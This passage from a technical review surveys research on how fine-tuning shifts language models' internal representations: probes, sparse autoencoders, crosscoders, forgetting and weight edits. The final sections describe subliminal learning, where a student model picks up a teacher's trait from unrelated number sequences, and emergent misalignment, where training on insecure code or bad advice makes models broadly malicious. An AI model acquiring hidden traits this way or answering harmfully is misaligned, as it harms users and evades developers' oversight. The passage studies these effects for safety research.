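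Checkpoints closer together in training had more similar directions. Similarity fell gradually within each stage of training and sharply between stages. The largest drop came between the base model and supervised fine-tuning, and the direction then stayed much the same through preference training and the final chat model. The pattern was nearly identical for all seven categories. As in Tsatsos's controls, the whole space of activations seems to have changed, not just one concept. The drop at fine-tuning is hard to interpret as a rate, though, because Maruyama and Pace don't know how many training steps separate those two checkpoints.

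They also tested each direction on other checkpoints. Directions from the first 1,000 or 10,000 steps worked throughout pretraining but worked less well on the fine-tuned models. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards worked on later checkpoints, including the fine-tuned ones, and directions from the fine-tuned models worked on checkpoints back to about step 80,000. A base model's direction could therefore classify prompts in the fine-tuned model despite the large shift between the two models, which agrees with Tsatsos's result.

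But this test was easy, because the harmful prompts and the ordinary instructions came from different datasets and used different words. A difference of means could separate them almost perfectly even in a model with random weights, and the direction from that model also reached a high AUC on later checkpoints. That direction can't have represented harmfulness, since the model hadn't learned anything yet. A high AUC for an old direction on these prompts is therefore weak evidence that the direction still tracks harmfulness.

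When they assigned the training labels at random, the resulting directions had an average AUC of 0.51 over 20 attempts. However, the results varied more between attempts at later checkpoints, so a single random direction could do surprisingly well or badly. This is a good reason to use dozens of control directions, as Tsatsos did, rather than one.

The steering results are harder to explain by vocabulary. Maruyama and Pace added directions from six checkpoints to the final chat model and measured how often it refused requests. The earliest directions tended to make its output incoherent. Those from about step 100,000 onwards had a modest effect of the expected sign on the refusal rate, and those from fine-tuned models had a much stronger one. The test suggests that an old direction can still classify well after losing much of its power to steer, although refusing a request is not the same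 as recognising harm. Tsatsos's study didn't include steering.

### When the old probe fails

By contrast, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that linear probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training in all six comparisons. The information was still there, because Dingeto fully restored the probes in all nine cases by fitting an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) between the old and new activations on the same texts, without using labels. A map that could only rotate the activations recovered about half of the lost performance. The rest required some stretching or shearing in 16 to 64 dimensions, which a measurement of angles alone can miss.

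In another experiment, Dingeto added a term to the training objective that pulled each activation towards a reconstruction of it. New probes then failed too, so training had removed the information rather than moved it. The model still predicted text as well as before, so the loss would not have shown in its ordinary performance.

It isn't clear why Dingeto's probes failed while Tsatsos's kept working after hundreds of thousands of training examples. Dingeto's models, a sandbox model for text generated from templates and the 160-million-parameter Pythia, were much smaller than any of Tsatsos's. But Dingeto cites a study by Duan that found the same failure and recovery in models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, so size is probably not the whole explanation. Comparing the number of training steps doesn't help much either, because the size of a step depends on the learning rate. Another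 difference is that Dingeto's probes were meant to read specific facts, such as the details of a short story, while Tsatsos's could use anything that distinguishes alarming requests from harmless ones.

Although their headline results seem to differ, both studies found that the activations changed and that a new or corrected linear probe could still detect the concept. Similarly, a project described by MATS, a research training programme, found that simple transformations of the activations sometimes partly explain why a base model's probe does poorly on the fine-tuned model.

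There is also a theoretical reason to expect such transformations. Marconato and colleagues prove that a linear map relates the final activations of models that output equal probabilities, and Lee and Kondor prove an approximate version for models whose outputs nearly agree. An old probe should therefore have a counterpart in the new model, though it may be a different vector. For example, if one model stores French along the first coordinate and gender along the second, and an equivalent model swaps them, the first model's French probe would detect gender in the other model.

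Lee and Kondor fitted maps on unlabelled texts to find the counterparts, then used them to move probes from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to other models. A toxicity probe had an AUC of 0.976 in the original model, 0.971 in a coding model from the same family and 0.926 in Mistral-7B. The AUC of a probe for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) fell from 0.974 to 0.838 in the coding model and 0.669 in Mistral-7B. In a model with random weights, the two probes had AUCs of 0.580 and 0.522. A fitted map is worth trying when an old probe fails, but the moved probe needs testing for each concept. The theorem covers only the final layer, and Lee and Kondor note that middle layers may not be related so simply.

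### Drift in the weights

Some studies use similar language for changes in the weights. In *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) trained a small transformer on several tasks, then on one task alone until it got worse at another. Training on the original mixture for 100 more steps restored the lost ability, and they asked whether they could have predicted the direction of this recovery in weight space.

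The few directions that dominate the gradients for the lost task accounted for only a modest part of the weight change during recovery when measured just before it, and for almost none when measured before the forgetting. These directions also turned substantially within the 100 steps. In a similar experiment with LoRA, the first few recovery steps predicted the weight change much better, capturing 77% of the total.

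A gradient can turn even if French still adds the same vector to the activation, because the gradient also depends on the error signal, which changes as the model corrects its mistakes. So the result doesn't mean that concepts change direction within 100 steps. A companion paper, *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026), cautions against treating weight updates and steering vectors as interchangeable. The result is relevant here only because we may not be able to predict the directions of later updates from those of the first ones.

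### Training that limits the drift

Developers could also try to stop the representations from moving so much in the first place. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this with a penalty on changes to the most important part of each weight matrix. Every matrix has some input directions that it amplifies most, each with a matching output direction. If the columns of V and U are the top 768 of these input and output directions in the base model, the penalty is

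λ ‖Uᵀ(W − W₀)V‖²

where W₀ is the original matrix and λ sets the strength. If U and V included every direction, this would be the ordinary penalty on distance from the base weights.

The method was tested by fine-tuning three chat models on mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B's average score on other subjects fell from 47.3 to 41.1 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 42.8 with the penalty. Its maths score was slightly higher with the penalty. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average scores on other subjects were almost equal under the two methods, at 43.3 and 43.4. The penalty also reduced the rotation of the leading output directions in the weight matrices and kept the average activations closer to the original model's.

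That makes it more plausible that old probes would still work, but the experiments didn't test any probes, and the penalty doesn't keep a concept's direction fixed. Suppose W₀ has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0.5), and we protect only the strongest input and output direction, which is (1, 0) for both. The penalty then applies only to the top-left entry. Fine-tuning could change the bottom-left entry from 0 to 1 without penalty, and an input feature along (1, 0) would then produce an output along (2, 1) instead of (2, 0), a turn of 27 degrees.

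Dingeto's method trains a model to keep chosen content linearly readable. During training, small linear classifiers detect the content from the model's activations, and their errors count towards the model's loss. The classifiers can adjust as the model changes. In Pythia-160M, new probes trained afterwards detected 64 chosen words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the method. The method raised the language-modelling loss by an estimated 0.010 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of that loss). Because the probes were new, this result shows that the content stayed linearly readable, but not that it stayed along the same vector.

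## Whether features keep their meaning and use

A probe trained before fine-tuning can keep working even if fine-tuning has changed the feature it reads. The vector for French might stay the same, but different texts, such as English ones about Paris, might start to activate the feature, or later layers might use the feature differently. Researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders to look for such changes in thousands of features at once.

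### Similar activations, different codes

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, including deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), solving school maths problems (GSM8K) and refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak). Chopra started from the instruction-tuned version, so the experiment measures what further fine-tuning does to a chat model.

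As training went on, Chopra ran the starting model and the fine-tuned one on the same 100 held-out examples per task and computed the cosine between their activations. Chopra then put both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the starting model and compared the resulting codes, meaning the lists of feature values. These are the cosines after 2,000 training examples, for an autoencoder with 262,144 features:

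| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Codes, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Codes, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

On MultiNLI, the cosine between the codes at layer 22 fell steadily from 0.740 after 400 examples to 0.557 after 2,000, while the cosine between the activations fell only from 0.971 to 0.960. Chopra concludes that the meaning changed significantly even though the activations appeared stable.

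But the cosine of 0.960 makes the activations look more stable than they were. It corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, so an activation that kept its length would have moved by 28% of that length. As in the measurements of rotation, a few large coordinates that barely change can also keep the cosine high, even if the others change a lot. The autoencoder may remove much of what these large coordinates contribute, because it subtracts a fixed vector before computing the code. For example, subtracting (10, 0, 0) from both (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) lowers their cosine from 0.99 to 0.

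The autoencoder's threshold can exaggerate the difference further, because a feature whose score falls below it gets a value of zero. Suppose two features both have a threshold of 1, and their scores change from (1.02, 0.98) to (0.98, 1.02). The cosine between the scores is 0.999, but the code changes from (1.02, 0) to (0, 1.02), so the cosine between the codes is 0. It is 0 even if the two features have similar decoder vectors and so may mean nearly the same thing.

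Chopra argues that any change in the codes must reflect a genuine change in representation, since the autoencoder stays fixed. The activations must have changed if the codes did, but a feature's old label may no longer fit. Chopra did not run a control that adds random vectors of the same length as the real shifts to the original activations, which would show how much any disturbance of that size changes the codes. Chopra also did not check how well the autoencoder reconstructs the fine-tuned activations. Without these controls, the low cosines could come from changed features or from using the autoencoder on activations unlike those it was trained on.

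Chopra suggests that safety training acts earlier in the network, but the evidence for this is also weaker than it appears. The paper reports that, unlike the other tasks, safety training flipped 30 features on or off at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. These totals don't include all the features that flipped, because the analysis kept only the ten most frequently flipped features for each direction of change it had marked as an outlier. The totals are 30 and 10 because there were three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

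### Using a base model's autoencoder on the chat model

Earlier work had found that autoencoders trained on a base model also reconstruct the activations of its chat version well, and had attributed this to the similarity of the two models' activations. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) measured reconstruction and tested that explanation on six base models from the Gemma-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and their chat versions. Galichin and colleagues trained autoencoders at three depths of each base model, each with 65,536 features, of which 100 could be active at once.

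One study tested autoencoders trained on a base model by measuring the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. Switching from ordinary pretraining text to chat text on the base model raised this fraction by about 5%. Switching to the chat model's activations added another 2% to 3%. Most of the increase in error therefore came from the type of text and would have occurred without any fine-tuning. Autoencoders trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than those transferred from the base models, despite training on only a quarter as many tokens.

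Qwen2.5 was an exception, because its base-model autoencoders lost almost nothing in any of these tests. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the training data of Qwen's base models.

To find out whether similar activations explained the good reconstruction, they picked out the tokens for which the base and chat activations had a cosine below 0.9. These were 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. For these tokens they computed

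error ratio = ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² / ‖h_chat − h_base‖²

where ĥ_chat is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the chat activation. A ratio below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The ratios were between 0.3 and 0.7, so the autoencoder captured much of what had changed. Of the features active in either model, only 10% to 50% were active in both. With 100 active features in each model, that is between 18 and 67 in common.

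This is better evidence of changed features than Chopra's, because an autoencoder that didn't suit the chat model at all should have reconstructed these tokens badly. Galichin and colleagues call the change "feature drift", meaning that the old features remain but activate on different texts or with different strengths. In the formula for the activation shift, this is mostly a change in the values, AΔz, not in the vectors.

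I would be more cautious about claiming that fine-tuning creates no new features. A combination of old vectors may describe any activation shift, including a rotated or entirely new feature, and a large dictionary will fit part of it by chance. For example, in 2,880 dimensions, the best 100 of 65,536 random vectors would capture roughly a quarter of a random vector's squared length.

Galichin and colleagues also studied in detail how Gemma-2-2B's chat version refuses harmful requests. They ranked features by how much more they activated on harmful requests than on harmless ones, separately in the base and chat models. The two top-64 lists shared only 5 features. They then combined the features in each list to approximate the chat model's difference of means. The chat model's combination reached a cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.34 for the base model's, and in interventions it influenced refusals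 much more. Features from the base model's autoencoder therefore contribute to the new behaviour, but even the better combination left 74% of the squared length of the difference of means unexplained.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied one fixed autoencoder to 13 checkpoints of a model during GRPO training. The features changed gradually, and most of the substantial changes were in about ten of them. The largest change in any feature's mean value was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. This fits the small effects of reinforcement learning that Tsatsos and Specht and colleagues found by other methods. But a feature's use could change without moving its mean, for example if it became more active on recipes and less active on contracts. Activations also tend to get longer in later layers, which may explain part of the increase with depth.

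Some effects of fine-tuning do not appear in the autoencoder's features. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* split the activations of Pythia models into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error, then tried to detect from each part whether a document was in the fine-tuning data. Detection was worse from the reconstruction than from the full activation, and the error contained much of the missing signal.

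### How a crosscoder separates shared and new features

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, which gives it a chance to learn features that only one of them has. It takes the base model's activation h_B and the fine-tuned model's activation h_F for the same token, and computes a single list of feature values from both:

f = ReLU(E_B h_B + E_F h_F + b)

Each feature i then has two decoder vectors, one for each model. The crosscoder uses the same values with both sets of vectors to reconstruct the two activations (leaving out constant offsets):

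ĥ_B = f₁d₁ᴮ + f₂d₂ᴮ + …
ĥ_F = f₁d₁ᶠ + f₂d₂ᶠ + …

In one common form, training minimises the two squared reconstruction errors plus a penalty μ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴮ‖ + ‖dᵢᶠ‖), which favours few active features and short vectors.

After training, we compare the lengths of each feature's two vectors. If both are long, the models share the feature, and the angle between them shows whether its direction has changed. If the base model's vector is close to zero, the feature appears to be new. If the fine-tuned model's vector is close to zero, fine-tuning appears to have removed the feature.

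The penalty can make a shared feature look new. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 0.4 to the base activation and 2 to the fine-tuned one whenever it is active, and μ is 1. If the crosscoder reconstructs a contribution of true length s with length x, the loss is (s − x)² + x. This is smallest when x = s − 0.5, or when x is zero if s is below 0.5. The crosscoder therefore gives the feature a length of 1.5 in the fine-tuned model and 0 in the base model. We would conclude that fine-tuning had created the feature, when it had only made an existing feature five times stronger.

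The crosscoder can also split a shared feature in two without increasing the penalty. One shared feature with a value of 1 and two vectors of length 1 adds 2μ to the penalty. A base-only feature and a fine-tuned-only feature that are always active together add μ each. Limiting the number of active features, instead of penalising their strength, would favour the single shared feature. It would also remove the pressure to shrink weak contributions to zero.

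Feature drift causes a problem under either rule, because a crosscoder computes only one value per feature for both models. If a feature is active on recipes in both models but on contracts only in the fine-tuned one, a shared feature can't describe its activity on contracts, so the crosscoder needs an extra feature with a vector only in the fine-tuned model. The same change would count as an old feature activating on new texts if a base-model autoencoder were used, but as a new feature in the crosscoder. If the "new" vector is nearly parallel to one of the base model's existing features, the model has probably not learned a new direction.

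*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* used crosscoders to study fine-tuning for reasoning. It found that the training repurposed features shared by the base and fine-tuned models and suppressed others that only the base model had. Steering the base model with the relevant features improved its performance by 3.46%, which is some evidence that it already had part of the ability. Galichin and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning for reasoning strengthened a direction for backtracking that already existed in the base model. These results make reuse plausible for abilities that the base model partly has, but we can learn less from them about facts or skills absent from its training data.

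### Performance does not reveal the representation

A prompt containing a few worked examples can improve a model's performance on a task about as much as fine-tuning does. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on the same question-answering task and found very different internal structures. In the first half of the network, prompting with examples organised the activations by the content of the questions, while fine-tuning left the content more mixed. In the second half, the fine-tuned models' activations distinguished the answers more clearly.

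Fine-tuning can also reorganise the representations of entities that the fine-tuning data never mentions. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measured how far the activations for held-out entities moved during fine-tuning, and how much their positions relative to each other changed. Both measures rose, so the activations had rearranged rather than all shifting together. Self-distillation, which uses a model's own predictions as training targets, reduced both effects.

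### Fast suppression and slow forgetting

If a model stops doing something after fine-tuning, it may have lost the relevant representation or only stopped using it in its output. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies the difference using an artificial language with a known hidden structure.

The language has 24 symbols at each of several levels. A sequence starts from one symbol at the top, which expands into a pair of symbols at the level below. Each of these expands into another pair, and after four rounds of expansion there are 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol has six possible expansions, which work like synonyms. No pair can come from two different symbols, so each sequence has only one possible derivation.

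Luo and colleagues trained a 12.6-million-parameter transformer to predict the next token in this language. They then deleted three of the six expansions for every symbol and continued training on sequences that used only the other three. This is a little like taking a model that knows British and American spelling and training it further on American texts alone. The word "colour" never appears in the new data, but nothing explicitly penalises it.

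They measured the model's behaviour by how often it used deleted expansions in its own output. To test its representations, they replaced one remaining expansion in a sequence with a deleted synonym and compared the final activations for the two versions. Before fine-tuning, the two activations were almost identical.

The deleted expansions soon fell from about half of the expansions in the model's output to almost none. The activations for synonyms remained similar for orders of magnitude more training steps, and during that time the model could still use deleted expansions in the preceding text to predict what came next.

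The result shows that the model continued to treat the expansions as synonyms, which is a claim about meaning. It doesn't show that the representation kept the same direction. Luo and colleagues compared activations within each checkpoint, and they also trained new linear probes on each checkpoint, which gave similar results. Both tests would still have succeeded if fine-tuning had rotated the representations of all the synonyms together.

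### Why the two changes take different amounts of time

Luo and colleagues explain the fast change with a simplified model in which only the final linear layer learns. The first training step then changes each token's score in proportion to the difference between its old and new probabilities. At higher levels of the grammar, more routes lead from a symbol to a token, and their effects partly average out. If k expansions remain, the difference shrinks by a factor of about √k per level, so the time needed to suppress the deleted expansions at level ℓ should grow as

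t ∝ k^(ℓ/2)

With three remaining expansions, the top level should take about 3^1.5, or 5.2, times as long as the bottom one. The curves for the four levels lined up after this correction.

They attribute the slow change to noise. The Adam optimiser moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. If the steps all have the same sign, the weight moves ηt after t steps. If their signs are random, it typically moves only η√t. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight would take 100 steps to move 0.1 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

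This predicts that tripling the learning rate should make a steady change three times as fast and a change due to noise nine times as fast. Luo and colleagues trained at three learning rates and found that the model's behaviour fit the pattern for steady change, while its representations fit the pattern for noise. In another test, they altered the loss so that it no longer lowered the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The behaviour stopped changing, but the representations deteriorated as quickly as before. Together, these experiments are good evidence that the slow forgetting isn't a continuation of the suppression.

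Pulling the weights towards their original values delayed or prevented the slow forgetting, without delaying the change in behaviour. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls all weights towards zero, could make the forgetting happen sooner.

The linearised account of fine-tuning only partly worked in this early period, even though the representations hardly changed. Luo and colleagues trained a linearised version of the model, which kept the base model's gradients fixed. It began to suppress the deleted expansions at the right time only at the bottom level and was too slow at the others. The model's representations can therefore keep their meaning while its gradients change enough to affect fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues say they can't yet explain why their formula for the timing holds at the higher levels.

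Suppressed behaviour was often easy to restore. When retrained on the full language before the slow forgetting began, the model relearned the deleted expansions at the upper three levels faster than a new model could learn them. Relearning the bottom level took longer than learning it from scratch, because the model first had to undo the suppression. Relearning also slowed before the representations had deteriorated, so recovery time depends on more than what the model still represents. This experiment used only one random seed.

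### From an artificial language to French

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 34-million-parameter model trained on documents that switched randomly between English and French sentences. When they fine-tuned it on English alone, it stopped writing French long before step 100. Its activations for coherent French sentences started to resemble those for the same sentences with the words shuffled only after about step 100. When they resumed training on both languages before that point, the model recovered its French almost immediately, but after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning it needed almost as much training as a model that had never seen French.

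English and Turkish gave similar results, so the effect doesn't depend on two languages having similar grammar. But the slow stage was not very slow, since 100 steps at 64 sequences of 512 tokens per step is only about 3.3 million tokens. A developer can't assume that a suppressed ability will survive ordinary fine-tuning, or that it will disappear.

The evidence from larger models is weaker. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder to use one style of code formatting, and found a similar separation only in limited cases.

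### When an edited behaviour returns

Conversely, a behaviour can return while an earlier change to the weights stays in place. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five models to change a behaviour, then trained the models further on ordinary data.

How much of the change survived seemed to depend on the data. Supervised fine-tuning removed an average of 69% of the change to one behaviour, although only about 0.1% of the examples contradicted the edited behaviour. It removed an average of 27% of a different edit, which made answers shorter, but this ranged from no loss in some models to complete loss in one. Both edits survived reinforcement learning almost unchanged. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so we can't conclude that reinforcement learning preserves edits better in general.

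To see whether training had reversed the edit, Glass and colleagues treated the edit E and the later weight update U as long vectors and computed the share undone:

−(U · E) / ‖E‖²

For example, if the edit E is (1, 0) and the update U is (−0.005, 0.3), the update undoes 0.5% of the edit, even though it is almost a third as long. In the real models, training never undid more than 0.79% of the edit. Across 20 runs, the return of the original behaviour did not correlate significantly with how far training had restored what the edit removed or strengthened, though 20 runs could easily be too few to detect a modest correlation.

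Glass and colleagues suggest that the models came to produce the behaviour in another way, but didn't identify it or test whether the edited direction still controls the behaviour after training. For now, checking whether such an edit still works requires testing the model's behaviour, since finding the edit intact in the weights is not enough.

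## When fine-tuning follows existing linear structure

Measurements of a base model's linear structure can help predict what fine-tuning will do, although the hypothesis doesn't determine it. They can indicate which facts the model will be able to build on. In one special setting, they can also be used before training starts to estimate the approximate direction in which activations will shift.

### Which facts a model can build on

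A model may reliably recall that Paris is in Europe and still be unable to use this fact when it learns something new. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested what determines whether it can. They took a relation that a model had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then fine-tuned the model on the labels for some of the places, without mentioning continents, and tested it on the rest. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris can reliably get Munich right only by using something it already represents about both cities. The prompts presented the labels as emblems in a novel, so the model didn't have to learn false facts about the world.

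They measured how linearly readable the original answers were by training a probe on the base model's activations at the subject (such as "Paris"), after reducing each activation to the 16 directions in which the activations varied most. A relation's score was the probe's accuracy on subjects it hadn't seen, minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. They also measured how well the base model recalled the original answers. Fine-tuning updated all the weights, and every model learned its training examples perfectly, so a wrong answer for Munich can't come from failing to learn the answer for Paris.

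They did this for 70 relations in each of eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated, across relations, with the fine-tuned model's accuracy on held-out subjects:

| Measured before fine-tuning | Controlling for | Correlation, range over the eleven models |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readability | Nothing | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability | Recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
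| Linear readability | Recall, number of answers, number of training subjects, subject frequency | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | Nothing | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall | Linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

Subject frequency is how often the subjects occur in a large pretraining corpus. Even with all four controls, linear readability accounts for about half to two-thirds of the remaining variation between relations. The result hardly changed when Mehri and Schütze repeated the experiment on one model with 13 other kinds of label instead of animals.

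The mistakes followed a similar pattern. If a fine-tuned model answers "zebra" for Munich, one can translate this back to "Asia" and check whether the probe would have made the same mistake. Mehri and Schütze did this for 37,571 wrong answers, splitting the credit when several explanations named the same answer. The probe's three highest-ranked answers received credit for 21.5% of the errors, and the base model's three highest-ranked answers for 11.5%. When they shuffled each model's wrong answers among its errors, the figures were 8.8% and 7.3%. The fine-tuned models therefore tended to make the probe's mistakes, though its answers accounted for only about a fifth of the errors.

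Gradient descent gives some reason to expect fine-tuning to follow existing linear structure, because a step on one text affects the model's output on other texts in proportion to how much their activations overlap, as measured by the dot product. Suppose Paris has the activation (1, 0.2), Munich (1, −0.2) and Tokyo (−1, 0.1). Paris has an overlap of 0.96 with Munich and −0.98 with Tokyo, so a step that makes the output "crab" more likely for Paris also makes it more likely for Munich and less likely for Tokyo. Now suppose instead that two European cities are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two Asian ones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Later, non-linear layers could still recover each city's continent, but no linear probe could separate the European cities from the Asian ones. The overlap between the two European cities is −2, so training a linear layer to output "crab" for one of them would make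 "crab" less likely for the other.

But Mehri and Schütze needed more than the hypothesis to make this prediction. The weak version doesn't specify which relations are linear, so they had to measure readability separately for each one. How well the new labels fit the old structure also depends on the training data, and they chose labels that followed the original answers exactly. If the novel had given crabs to coastal cities and zebras to inland ones, a clear direction for continents might not have helped.

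The evidence is also correlational. Some relations may simply have more predictable answers, which would help both a probe and a fine-tuned model, since they learn from the same subjects. To test whether linearity itself matters, one could compare the linear probe with a non-linear one, or train a model so that one relation becomes more linear and nothing else changes. The results also predict only which knowledge generalises, not how activations move, because Mehri and Schütze measured the fine-tuned models' answers and not their activations.

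### Training on a steered model's outputs

Research on subliminal learning has produced a more direct prediction about activations. Alex Cloud and co-authors found that a model can pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" copy of the same model, fine-tuned on those numbers, also came to prefer owls.

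Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation based on directions. Their teacher was usually Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a system prompt (a standing instruction) such as "You love cats." They removed any number sequences that might refer to cats and trained the student on 10,000 of the others, using LoRA with rank 8. They then computed two vectors:

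v_teacher = average of (activation with the cat prompt − activation with a neutral prompt)

v_student = average of (student's activation − original model's activation), both with the neutral prompt

The second is the average activation shift from fine-tuning. One can compute the first before any fine-tuning takes place.

The model named cats as its favourite animal 2.0% of the time before training and 67.7% of the time afterwards, averaged over six runs. The cosine between the teacher and student vectors rose steadily during training, but stayed near 0.1 for students trained on ordinary number sequences. The match between teacher and student remained after Blank and colleagues subtracted the average over traits to remove any similarity due to a component that all number sequences share.

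The vectors also affected behaviour. Adding v_student to the original model made it prefer cats without any fine-tuning. Undoing the student's shift along v_student removed more than half of the preference. When Blank and colleagues removed v_teacher from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the student learned almost no preference. They chose the layer and strength separately for these experiments, so the results show what a well-chosen vector can do. The researchers don't claim that the vector explains the whole effect.

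Researchers can even predict which traits will transfer by steering the original model. Blank and colleagues did this with the vectors for 16 animals and found a correlation of 0.75 between the results and what students learned from number sequences. Steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students didn't learn to prefer any of them.

The number sequences did not have this effect on other models. Students of other sizes from the same Qwen2.5 family chose cats at rates between 3.7 points below and 0.7 points above their original rates. A direction in the teacher therefore helps predict the shift only in a student that starts from the same or nearly the same weights.

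### Random vectors work too

A control by Blank and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that the student learns to love cats because the model already has a direction for loving cats. They replaced the teacher's system prompt with a steering vector, which in some runs was random. Students trained on the resulting numbers shifted along the random vector too. Within 1,000 steps, the cosine between the shift and the steering vector was above 0.5 for every vector they tried, whereas two random vectors in a layer of this size would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The student showed a recognisable trait only if the vector was meaningful.

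We can see why by looking at the last layer. Suppose the student's final activation is h and the teacher's is h + v, where v can be any vector. If γ(y) is the output vector for token y, the direction in which h should move to reduce the loss is

−g = Σ (P_teacher(y) − P_student(y)) γ(y)

and its dot product with v is

−g · v = Σ (P_teacher(y) − P_student(y)) (γ(y) · v)

Adding v raises a token's score by γ(y) · v, so it moves probability towards tokens for which this number is large. The sum is therefore positive unless v raises every score equally, in which case the output doesn't change.

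In the four-word model, for example, let the student's activation be (−1, 0) and v be (0, 1). The teacher gives French words a probability of 50%, compared with the student's 27%. The student's first step is in the direction (0.23, 0.23), which has a cosine of 0.71 with v. Further steps would turn the total shift towards v, because no other shift reproduces the teacher's probabilities exactly.

This calculation doesn't require v to represent a concept, so it would hold even if the linear representation hypothesis were false. It depends on the data coming from a teacher that is the student plus a constant vector, which makes learning that vector a simple way to imitate the teacher. Most fine-tuning data come from people or from quite different models, and for these there may be no single vector that would make the base model write similar text.

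### The optimiser and the rank of the update

In a full network, a step changes weights in many layers, so a push along v may not produce a shift along v. Blank and colleagues found that the gradients on the teacher's data had only a small component along v_teacher. Adam and RMSProp, optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight, turned this small component into a large shift. Plain gradient descent did not, even with the learning rate tuned to reach a similar training loss.

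The reason seems to be that a few LoRA weights have very large gradients, which dominate a plain gradient step. Blank and colleagues tested this by freezing the tenth of the weights that Adam would have slowed down most and giving all the others the same scale. The student then learned the trait without Adam. They have no deeper explanation for why this matters. They also report that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) got plain gradient descent to work after tuning its settings, but they couldn't replicate that result. So the choice of optimiser matters a great deal, but Adam may not be strictly required.

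There is a similar dispute about LoRA. Full fine-tuning did not transfer the preference in any of the three models Blank and colleagues tested. With artificial steering vectors, full fine-tuning still produced a shift along the vector, but the cosines were only above 0.3. The comparison isn't clean, because they ran full fine-tuning with a learning rate ten times lower than LoRA's and for three passes through the data instead of ten.

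Nief and colleagues also found no effect with full fine-tuning, and with LoRA the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. Students trained with a system prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant." did not show the trait without it.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the effect depends less on rank than Nief and colleagues found. It trained Qwen3-VL, which handles images and text, on number sequences. Training raised the log-probability of the answers showing the trait by an average of 3.87 at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256, and students trained with full fine-tuning still generated cats more often than the original model. The two studies used different models and measures, which may explain the disagreement. Calling the effect a "LoRA artifact" is probably too strong, but nobody could have predicted its size from the teacher's vector alone.

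### Why narrow training can spread

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning changes a model's behavior much more than the training data seem to require. Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful or malicious answers to unrelated questions. Later researchers got the same effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations about extreme sports.

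Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, explain this by comparing two ways a model could fit such data. The general solution is to give bad answers to everything, and the narrow one is to give bad answers only in the training domain. They found a linear representation of each, and could use the direction for general misalignment to control the behaviour. Models fine-tuned on different datasets converged on this same direction. To get the narrow solution, they had to add to the loss a KL divergence term, which penalises a model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model.

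The general representation achieved a lower training loss than the other, was more robust to perturbations, and had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. The paper therefore describes the general solution as more efficient and more stable, and argues that this is why training favours it.

The spillover that Awasthi and colleagues analysed shows how training can favour a general solution. Suppose the score for a bad answer is w · x, and every medical question in the data has x = (3, 1), where the first number represents a feature shared by all requests for advice and the second a feature of medical questions only. To raise the score by 1, gradient descent changes w by (0.3, 0.1), which also raises the score for a financial question at (3, 0) by 0.9. Changing w by (0, 1) would fit the medical data equally well and leave the financial score unchanged, but that change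 is about three times as long as the one gradient descent makes. A penalty on changes to financial answers would push the weights towards the longer change.

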